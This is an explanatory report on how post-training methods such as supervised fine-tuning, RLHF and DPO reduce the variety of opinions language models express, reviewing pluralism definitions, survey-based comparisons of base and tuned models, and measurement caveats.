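# How preference fine-tuning narrows the range of opinions in language models

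## How language models are trained and what a range of views means

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training includes preference fine-tuning, in which raters compare answers to the same prompt and the model is trained to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. After post-training, models usually give a smaller range of answers, which can mean a smaller range of opinions on questions people disagree about. In this report, narrowing means that opinions vary less across many answers or that fewer viewpoints appear within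 individual answers.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives an early example. It compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", an odd question that people could answer in many ways, the base model gave different replies from one try to the next. The tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one definitive answer, in almost the same words, and its probability for each successive word was often above 99%. At 99% per word, a thirty-word reply comes out identical about three times in four. The replies were this similar even at temperature 1, where a program picks each word in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so the sameness came from the model and not from the sampling.

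The post's author originally attributed the effect to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference fine-tuning, and named it in the title. The author later learned that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, which left the cause unresolved but did not undermine the observation itself.

Tuned models can also keep giving the same answer when told directly to vary it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a later tuned model from OpenAI, to output A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It output A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it output only B. Base models are also unreliable at this kind of task, so they are a baseline for comparison rather than a gold standard.

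### Next-token prediction and the frequencies of views

Pretraining uses text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average loss over the text.

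To see what this does to opinions, take a question that Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use as an illustration: should the city expand car-free streets? In their made-up population 50% want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. Suppose the training text contains this question many times, with answers in those proportions. If p(y) is the share of answer y in the text and q(y) is the model's probability for it, the average charge is

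−Σ p(y) log q(y) = entropy(p) + KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence on the right measures how far q is from p. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. With natural logarithms, a model that matches the text's 50/30/20 split has an average loss of 1.03, and a model that gives each answer a third of the time has an average loss of 1.10. A model that puts 98% on broad expansion and 1% on each of the others has an average loss of 2.31, because the text gives one of those other answers half of the time.

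Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The 50/30/20 split has an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers, while the model at 98% has about 0.11. Researchers can compute entropy without surveying anyone, but it ignores which answer gets which probability. A model that gave 50% to keeping current access and 20% to broad expansion would match the population's entropy but misrepresent its opinions. Low entropy is also not always a fault, because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a concentrated distribution is accurate where people largely agree.

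*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), whose vocabulary much of the later work has adopted, relies on this argument about cross-entropy, with some cautions. A model trained on the same text more than once can overfit to it. The surrounding text also often hints at the answer, so a base model given the question as part of a cycling forum should predict what cyclists would write. And the relevant population is the people who wrote the training text, not the general public.

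Training on tokens may also not carry over to opinions, because people can word one opinion in thousands of ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies this problem for questions that have a right answer. It found that base models are well calibrated on meanings, even models with under a billion parameters. The confidence they place in an answer, added up over its different wordings, tends to match how often that answer is right. This makes it more plausible that token-by-token training carries over to opinions, but the paper did not test opinions.

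Some of the variety in a base model's output is useless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training removes such continuations, so a measure of lost variety that counts them will overstate how many views the model has lost.

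### The steps of post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a base model on prompts with example answers so that it replies in question-and-answer form. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but on different text, and developers apply it only to the answers. If a prompt has a single example answer, that answer's share is 100%, so the model that minimizes the loss gives it probability one, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. The loss that makes a base model match a spread of views can therefore make a fine-tuned model certain when the examples contain no such spread. This result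 holds for an idealized model on its training prompts, and real training may stop well short of that certainty.

Next, developers collect preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two or more candidate responses to each prompt, and raters choose between them or rank them, which produces a dataset of comparisons. A choice between two answers may not show how strongly the rater preferred one, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Language models can also do the rating, which scales better than hiring people but may carry the rating model's biases into the data.

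Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually starting from a copy of the fine-tuned model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for answers that raters are more likely to prefer.

In RLHF, the model then writes answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, typically the one produced by SFT. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods produce a model whose answers suit the raters better.

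The newest step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and the model learns to solve more of these tasks. Questions of opinion have no such check, so any change this step makes to the range of opinions is a side effect.

In practice, developers repeat, reorder and drop these steps. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through two rounds of supervised training and two of reinforcement learning, and preference reward models were used only in the final round, alongside problems with checkable answers. Several developers have since trained separate specialist models and merged their skills into one. Developers often leave out preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. The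 makers of the leading commercial models have not published their full recipes, so outsiders can't tell which step did what. They can learn more from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a reasoning version that went through SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards in that order. They released the data and the intermediate models, so other researchers can measure the range of answers after every stage.

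### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether a model has lost part of its range of views depends on what we measure. Sorensen and colleagues define three properties, and the question about car-free streets can illustrate all of them.

A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as a member of that population is. If it is asked the question 100 times, about 50 replies should favour broad expansion, 30 expansion with exemptions and 20 the current rules. Any claim of distributional pluralism has to name the population, because a model that matches one country or age group well can match another badly. A model can also match the population as a whole while misrepresenting groups within it, because the errors cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer the same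 option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reproduces the overall figure of 50% exactly.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable. A response, or a set of responses, is Overton-pluralistic if it covers all the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A single reply that set out all three positions on car-free streets would qualify. It would have to include the 20% position as well as the 50% one, but it would not have to reflect their shares. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision can produce false balance.

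Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a specified perspective. If a user tells the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, its answer on car-free streets should follow from that priority.

A model can gain one of these properties while losing another. A model that always replies with the same fair summary of the three positions has complete Overton pluralism. But it has no distributional pluralism, because hardly anyone in the population would answer by summarizing everybody else, and its entropy over kinds of reply is zero. A model that states a single position each time, in the proportions 50/30/20, matches the population exactly. Yet a user who asks it once hears one view, and a user who asks five times has about a one-in-three chance of never hearing the 20% position. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*,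 argue that post-training reduced distributional pluralism in Meta's Llama 2 while increasing Overton pluralism. On contested yes/no questions, the tuned model's replies were more alike, but more of them presented both sides.

Steerability can also vary independently of the other two. Dierking and colleagues call it default collapse when a model keeps to one perspective although the user has not asked for any in particular, and they note that such a model may still adopt other perspectives without difficulty when instructed to.

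A given model should not necessarily have all three kinds of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict, and that a customer-support assistant may need neither random variation in its answers nor a survey of opinion. They also accept that a model which matches a population's views will express that population's harmful opinions.

### The hypothesis that post-training reduces distributional pluralism

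In their 2024 paper, Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that current alignment techniques, meaning supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods, can reduce distributional pluralism with respect to internet users, which is how closely the model's spread of answers matches theirs. Their theoretical argument is that cross-entropy on text from many writers is lowest when the model gives each answer about as often as they do, while preference training gives no extra reward for matching how often people hold a view. They also compared base and tuned models on survey questions, and the results mostly supported the hypothesis.

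Removing the pressure towards matching does not by itself push a model towards a single answer, but maximising average reward can. Suppose the reward model scores broad expansion slightly above expansion with exemptions. A model that always gives the higher-scoring answer then earns a higher average reward than one that alternates, however small the gap. Only the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its earlier frequencies, and how much variety remains depends on the size of the gap relative to β.

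The choice of internet users as the population matters because they wrote much of the text that the base model learned to match. A base model may fit another population badly, and post-training could in principle improve that fit. Sorensen and colleagues make no firm prediction about Overton pluralism. They think it may emerge to the extent that users prefer it, but they also cite evidence that people like assertive answers, which would work against it.

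Several parts of post-training could cause the narrowing. The example answers may show only one view per question, or may all come from a few writers or a single model. Raters may share tastes and backgrounds, and they can't choose a view that none of the candidate responses expresses. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which averages over people who disagree. Optimization may then make the language model give a slightly higher-scoring answer almost every time. These effects can compound, because each step starts from what the previous step produced.

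## Survey questions: how much less tuned models' answers vary

Distributional pluralism compares a model with a population, so researchers can test it only on questions where they know how the population answers. Opinion surveys provide thousands of such questions. Most are multiple choice, so a model can answer with a single letter, and researchers can measure the probability it assigns to each letter.

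### How researchers poll a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set the pattern for this work. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American pollster, with the answers that thousands of people gave in each poll. To poll a model, they give it the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", and record the probability of each letter as the next token. They ignore all other tokens and normalize the letters' probabilities, dividing each by their total so that they add up to one.

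One of their example questions is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. They prompted text-davinci-003, a tuned model from OpenAI, to answer as a Democrat. Its log probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", and −13.4 and −14.8 for the two lesser amounts. These correspond to probabilities of 0.549, 0.449 and almost zero for the last two, which normalize to 55% "a great deal" and 45% "a fair amount".

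Normalization can hide how little probability a model puts on the answers. In these tests, the answer letters held at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more in tuned models. A base model's reported distribution may therefore reflect only a minority of its probability, with the rest on tokens that are not answers. Santurkar and colleagues also leave out the "refused" option and compare refusals separately. Tuned models rarely chose it, in some cases only 1–2% of the time.

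Other researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers. This takes more computation, but it works when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and people choose them in the proportions 40/30/20/10. A tuned model gives 97/1/1/1, and a program that picks at random gives 25/25/25/25.

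The 1-Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving some probability by one option costs that amount of probability. With ordered options, it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares. After one, two and three options, people have reached 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and the tuned model 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The gaps are 0.57, 0.28 and 0.09, which makes a distance of 0.94. Santurkar and colleagues turn the distance into a match between 0 and 1:

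match = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The tuned model's match is therefore 1 − 0.94/3, or about 0.69. Random answering has a distance of 0.50, so its match is about 0.83.

The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. It is the square root of the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. It is zero for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.83. If everybody answers "strongly agree", a model that always says "agree" and one that always says "strongly disagree" are equally far off by this measure, while the Wasserstein distance puts "agree" closer.

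Entropy and the spread ratio measure how much answers vary. To calculate the spread ratio, researchers number the options and divide the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's.

| Measure | People (40/30/20/10) | Tuned model (97/1/1/1) | Random answering (25 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein match | 1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
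| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Spread ratio | 1 | 0.37 | 1.12 |

On all four measures, random answers are closer to people's answers than the tuned model's are, even though they contain no information about what anyone thinks. A base model could likewise come close to people's answers without reflecting their opinions. This possibility affects every comparison between base and tuned models below.

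The two measures of variation can also give conflicting results. A model that chose "strongly agree" half the time and "strongly disagree" the other half would have a spread ratio of 1.5 but an entropy of only 0.69. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in current models on a six-item psychological scale. When the models had no description of a person to imitate, they chose only the midpoint and the two ends of a five-point scale, and 60% of their answers were the midpoint. The variance of their answers looked normal, but the mean entropy was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people.

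### The first comparisons, 2023 and 2024

Santurkar and colleagues gave survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some base and some tuned. Each of the 60 American demographic groups they examined was closer in its answers to the US public as a whole than any of the models was, and the newer tuned models tended to be further from the public than the base models. The most extreme model, text-davinci-003, put over 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. For example, it put over 99% on approval of Joe Biden.

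To see which opinions the model had narrowed to, they sharpened the answers of liberals, moderates and conservatives until nearly all of each group's weight was on its most common answer. The model's answers resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. Judged only by its top answers, the model would have seemed to represent Democrats well, even though Democrats disagree with one another on many of these questions.

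Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method beyond the United States. Their GlobalOpinionQA dataset has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs in many countries. They tested one Anthropic model that had been tuned with RLHF and with feedback based on written principles. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

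Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country changed its answers but did not always make them more varied. By default, it gave a probability of 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of both Americans and Russians hold. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it raised that option to 73.9% and cut "morally acceptable" to 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians choose it. Durmus and colleagues did not test the base version, so these results show that the model's answers varied less than people's, but not that tuning caused this.

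Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with tuned versions on 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that both Americans and Japanese had answered. To get base models to reply with a letter, they put a few example questions with answers before each survey question. They did this five times with randomly chosen example answers and averaged the results. The distances below are Jensen–Shannon distances, and a higher value means a model's answers are less like the American public's. The American answers had an average entropy of 0.99.

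| Base model and tuned version | Distance to US answers, before → after | Entropy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 1.38 → 1.15 |
| LLaMA, Tülu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 1.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chat | 0.43 → 0.56 | 1.20 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | 0.37 → 0.53 | 1.19 → 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.36 → 0.52 | 1.40 → 0.81 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002), GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 → 0.42 | 1.24 → 0.76 |

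Every tuned model's answers were further from Americans' answers than its base model's were, and the results for Japan and Germany were similar. All the base models' answers had more entropy than people's, and all the tuned models' answers except Alpaca's had less.

The exception was a 120-item personality questionnaire, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were closer to people's than davinci-002's were. The distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and entropy rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.90. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this pair because OpenAI has not said clearly whether davinci-002 is the base of GPT-3.5 Turbo or how it tuned the later model.

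### Newer models on the World Values Survey

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested newer models than these early comparisons did, and followed one model through its post-training. It used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries. For each pair, the model reads a persona of about 60 words describing a real respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in other people, and how traditional their values are. It then answers the question as that person, with a single number.

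Ziaei calculated the spread ratio for each question in each country and averaged the results. Ziaei followed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which the makers of Tülu 3 put through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ziaei trained the DPO version further on answers to other questions from the same survey. In the table, accuracy is the share of respondents whose exact answer the model predicted. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

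| Version of the model | Spread ratio | Accuracy | Ratio, Western countries | Ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.60 | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version after survey training | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

SFT removed half of the spread in the model's answers and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The later stages changed little, though DPO restored a small part of the spread. Ziaei calls the loss of spread "consensus collapse". The loss was much larger for non-Western countries than for Western ones, although the base model had shown no difference between the two groups.

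The other tuned models in the study also had ratios below 1, including GPT-4o at 0.58, Claude Opus 4 at 0.60, GPT-5.4-mini at 0.65 and Gemma 4 31B at 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratio, 0.87, but it predicted only 43.0% of answers correctly, and about a sixth of its replies were unusable. Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model from China, had a ratio of 0.73 and almost no gap between Western and other countries, so tuning does not always produce that gap.

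#### What survey training did

Ziaei trained the model with DPO on pairs of answers to 15 other questions. The preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was another person's answer to the same question. This made the model the most accurate in the study, but the improvement is smaller than it looks, because always giving each question's most common answer would be right 52.6% of the time with no variation. A model can therefore gain accuracy by moving towards the majority answer and dropping the others.

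The ratio after this training was 0.87 for the United Kingdom, 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. One question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, while Kenyans averaged 3.44. GPT-4o's answers did not vary on this question either. Few people would want an assistant to endorse the minority view, but a researcher who used the model to estimate Kenyan attitudes would get them badly wrong. The lack of variation caused less error on a question about the importance of family, because nearly everyone agrees that it is very important.

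#### Attempts to restore the spread

Ziaei first raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1. The main tests had used temperature 0, or greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable answer. At temperature 1, only 3.7% of the survey-trained Llama model's answers changed, and its spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For a Qwen model with the same kind of survey training, 7.1% of the answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Neither model's answers came closer to the human distribution.

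The next test used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Qwen 3.5 9B hardly changed when rewarded for predicting the respondent's exact answer. Ziaei then set the reward for each answer to the share of people in the respondent's country who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the spread ratio fell to 0.21.

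The 40/30/20/10 example shows why a reward built from the human distribution can have this effect. The four answers earn 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Because the reward scores answers one at a time, a model does best by always giving the most common answer, which earns 1 every time. A model that matches people's proportions earns 0.75 on average.

In a third test, which Ziaei calls prior mixing, a random 5% of the questions went to Qwen 3.5 9B and the rest to the survey-trained Llama model. On data set aside for this test, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria, while overall accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. In a preliminary sample, sending half of the questions to Qwen brought the overall ratio close to 1 but moved the answers further from the human distribution, because many of the answers on which Qwen differed were wrong. Qwen, which Ziaei describes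 as unaligned, is an instruction-tuned model without survey training, so the test did not show what mixing in a base model would do.

Ziaei also tried two prompts on GPT-4o. Asking it to answer as one randomly drawn person who fits the description raised the ratio from 0.61 to 0.68. Asking it for the probability of each answer, then having a program draw an answer using those probabilities, raised the ratio to 1.34. The second method brought the overall distribution closer to people's, but accuracy fell by 12 points, and the answers about family varied twice as much as people's.

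#### How far these results reach

The study has only six test questions, all in English, even for countries where people answered in other languages. Two of them also helped determine the value scores in the personas, but leaving them out did not change the trade-off between accuracy and spread. The base model received a plain text prompt and the tuned models received a chat prompt, so the format could explain part of the difference between them.

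Greedy decoding is a more serious limitation. Two respondents with the same persona always get the same answer, so all the measured spread comes from differences between personas. Even a model whose probabilities exactly matched how opinions divide among people with a given persona would give only one answer for it. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor giving the average answer for each persona would have a ratio of about 0.31. A ratio of 0.59 therefore doesn't prove that the model's underlying probabilities are too narrow. The fall from 1.22 is better evidence of narrowing, since Ziaei decoded both versions greedily. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya after survey training are also evidence, because they are lower than differences between personas alone could produce.

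The temperature test shows that the survey-trained models put nearly all their probability on a single answer, but Ziaei did not repeat it on the base model or on the version after SFT. Several studies have asked other tuned models the same questions repeatedly. Jang and colleagues paired personas with Pew questions and asked GPT-4o each combination 50 times at temperature 1. All 50 answers were the same in 57% of the combinations, and more than 45 were the same in 80%.

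*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) found even less variation in Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average entropy was 0.016 across 300 answers to each question in a Pew poll. But the prompt was to answer as an average American adult, which encourages the same answer every time, and the temperature was 0.7, which also reduces variety. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) collected 200 answers to each of a series of short descriptions of people, on topics such as hiring and fair wages. Its tuned models' answers varied less than people's.

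### Whether the base model's spread is only noise

If a base model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to opinion, tuning could reduce the variation without removing any views. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, made the most thorough case that the variation is unrelated to opinion. They polled 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts about people's lives. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly all answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Base models' answers had about the same entropy on both questions. The amount of variation depended far more on the model than on the question.

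Much of the pattern in the models' answers came from the letters labelling the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the options in different orders and found that every model favoured whichever answer was labelled A. The bias was strongest in small models and about as strong in tuned models as in base models. To remove it, they averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, or over a large sample of them. The base models' averaged answers were then close to uniform on every question, as if they had picked at random.

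A uniform average across the orders means that the content of the answers hardly influenced the choice, but the model may still have been certain on every prompt. For example, a model might always pick the option labeled A. A question with four options has 24 possible orders, and each answer has the label A in six of them. Each answer would then average 25%, which gives maximum entropy, even though the model was completely certain every time.

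The same point explains why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that tuned models mostly still had more entropy than people after averaging over the order of the answer options, while other researchers found that they had less. A tuned model can be nearly certain of its answer in each order and still change that answer when the order changes. Its measured variation is therefore very small when the order is fixed but large when results are averaged over orders.

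Tuning made the models respond more to content, since the entropy of their averaged answers varied more from question to question. It consistently brought their answers closer to the census figures only among the largest models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to random answering on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also examined the Pew and World Values Survey questions from the earlier studies, and again found that models looked most similar to the groups whose answers were closest to uniform. This second test is useful because a model has no life of its own to answer factual questions about, but may still have absorbed opinions on politics. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models best matched people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on lower incomes. Those groups' answers are the most evenly divided among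 the ideological, religious and income groups respectively, so a model that answered at random would seem to represent them too.

#### Evidence that the spread contains some information

Sorensen and colleagues tested part of this objection in their appendix. They shuffled each model's probabilities among the answers, which kept entropy the same but removed any connection to the content. Shuffling would not affect a model that gave every answer equal probability, but it moved all the base models in the table further from American answers, so their probabilities were not just flat. For the Llama 2 13B base model, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.51.

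But shuffling can't rule out a bias towards A. If people often choose the first option, a model that tends to pick A will match them by accident, and shuffling will break that match too. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in a random order. The match with the public fell slightly for all the models, but their ranking barely changed. The order of the options is therefore less likely to explain the difference between base and tuned models, though this result doesn't show how much better than random the base models are.

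Shuffling raised the distance for the tuned Llama 2 13B model from 0.53 to 0.67, but the gap between it and the base model stayed at 0.16. The gap for Gemma 7B was also 0.16 before and after shuffling. Concentration alone is enough to produce a gap of that size. The tuned models may be just as accurate as the base models about which answers are popular, and differ mainly in how much probability they give the other answers. Sorensen and colleagues did not report a score for random answering, so their results can't show whether the base models would beat it.

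When a test states the target probabilities, the result doesn't depend on what the model has learned about public opinion. Jang and colleagues told base and tuned versions of three open models to produce answers with given probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured the error as total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to reach the target. Over five targets, the average error was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned models.

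On average, the base models did no better than random answering, which would have had an error of 0.18 on the same targets. Two of those targets were uniform. On the 70/30 target, the base models had errors of 0.03 to 0.15, compared with 0.20 for random answering, so they followed the instruction at least in part. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had an even lower error on that target, 0.02, but did far worse than its base model on the uniform ones.

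#### Noise in tuned models and in people

Tuned models have measurement problems too, because the single view that one gives on a survey question may depend partly on how the researchers set out the options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order of the options for a small tuned model and found that its average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current tuned and reasoning models still lean strongly towards one side on yes/no questions, whatever the right answer. It also describes an earlier study of nine models by Tjuatja and colleagues, in which RLHF made models less sensitive to the changes in wording that bias people but more sensitive to other changes.

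Base models are still noisier than tuned models. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, they gave many more invalid answers, and their valid answers were less stable. Ziaei likewise thinks that some of the spread on a question about confidence in religious institutions was noise, because several models' answers varied more than people's did. Tuned models can also predict a particular person's views better. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave models all but one of a respondent's answers to a questionnaire and asked them to predict the missing one. The tuned versions tended to be more accurate than their base models.

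Human answers contain noise too, so an ideal model of a population would not be perfectly consistent. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people who answered the same personality question twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time. A Qwen model did so 54% of the time and a Gemma model 99%, and seven of the models were more consistent than people.

The noise objection weakens the claim that base models reflect public opinion and that tuning destroys this. It also means that researchers overstate the loss of variation if they measure it from the base model rather than from people. Llama 2 13B's entropy fell by 0.68 in tuning but ended only 0.48 below the American public's. In Ziaei's study, tuning cut the spread ratio by 52%, which left it 41% below the human level. The base models' variation above the human level did not reflect human disagreement, so losing it may be an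 improvement.

But the finding that tuned models' answers vary less than people's, on survey questions in a fixed order, does not depend on base models. It holds for letter probabilities, for repeated answers and for answers under many personas. There is also good evidence, from several model families, that tuned versions vary less than their base versions. It is unclear how much of the lost variation reflected real differences of opinion. To find out, researchers would have to poll both versions with the options in every order, report the entropy for each order separately, and compare both versions with random answering.

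## Open-ended questions: fewer stances across answers, more within each

A survey question makes a model choose one of the listed options. Most chatbot users get free-text answers, which may describe several positions instead of choosing one. The survey results therefore don't show that tuned models give confident, one-sided answers in ordinary use.

### Llama 2 before and after tuning

Lake and colleagues compared base and tuned models on ConflictingQA, a set of 434 short questions about controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Each can be answered yes or no, but a good reply usually needs to explain more.

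They tested three versions of Llama 2 7B. The first was the base model, prompted with only the question and a heading for the answer. The second was Llama 2 Chat, Meta's tuned version, with the same prompt. The third was the base model with URIAL, a longer prompt containing instructions for an assistant and three example exchanges. URIAL leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any difference between the first and third versions comes from the prompt.

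Each version answered every question five times. Lake and colleagues measured how alike two replies were by dividing the number of distinct word stems that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one. GPT-4 scored the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison.

| Version | Similarity between replies | Helpfulness | Length (base model = 1) |
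|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.17 | 2.21 | 1 |
| Llama 2, base with URIAL | 0.23 | 4.00 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 4.78 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 4.37 | 2.6 |

The tuned models' replies shared more words, but word overlap is a poor measure of opinion. "The city should expand car-free streets" and "the city should not expand car-free streets" take opposite positions but differ by only one word. Long replies on one topic also tend to overlap more than short ones because they contain more words.

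Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 label the stance of each Llama 2 reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other", where "other" meant that the reply was off topic or didn't answer the question. Most of the base model's replies took one side and few presented both, whereas most of the tuned model's replies presented both.

They then calculated the entropy of the five labels for each question. Entropy is 0 if all five replies have the same label, 0.50 if four agree and one differs, and at most 1.33. The tuned model's entropy was usually much lower than the base model's, and the URIAL prompt also made the base model more consistent. Off-topic replies counted as a fourth stance, so part of the base model's higher entropy came from replies that expressed no view.

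These results are the basis for the claim that tuning moved Llama 2 from distributional to Overton pluralism.

### Whether tuning removed anything useful

A two-sided reply could still omit things that the base model sometimes mentioned. To look for such omissions, Lake and colleagues compared each tuned reply with five base replies on 50 open-ended questions from a second dataset, LIMA-OE. This dataset includes requests for advice and questions such as who is the greatest woman in history. GPT-4 rated how fully the tuned reply covered the information in each base reply, and how helpful the base reply was.

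Most base replies that contained new information were unhelpful, and the tuned model covered most of what the helpful ones contained. Their poster illustrates this with a question about which medicine to take for a cold. One base reply recommended common painkillers, a second recommended a hot bath, fluids and rest, and a third warned against unnecessary antibiotics. A fourth was a fragment of computer data listing doses, and a fifth explained how drugs are classified. The single tuned reply included painkillers, fluids, rest and the point about antibiotics, but not the data fragment.

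This is good evidence about advice, but it doesn't transfer easily to opinions. Rest and painkillers are compatible, so one reply can recommend both without weakening either. A reply that reports two opposing positions usually can't argue for each as strongly as someone who holds it. The helpfulness score could also hide the loss of an opinion. If a base model answers a contested question with one blunt sentence, a judge may call the reply unhelpful even though it expresses a view many people hold.

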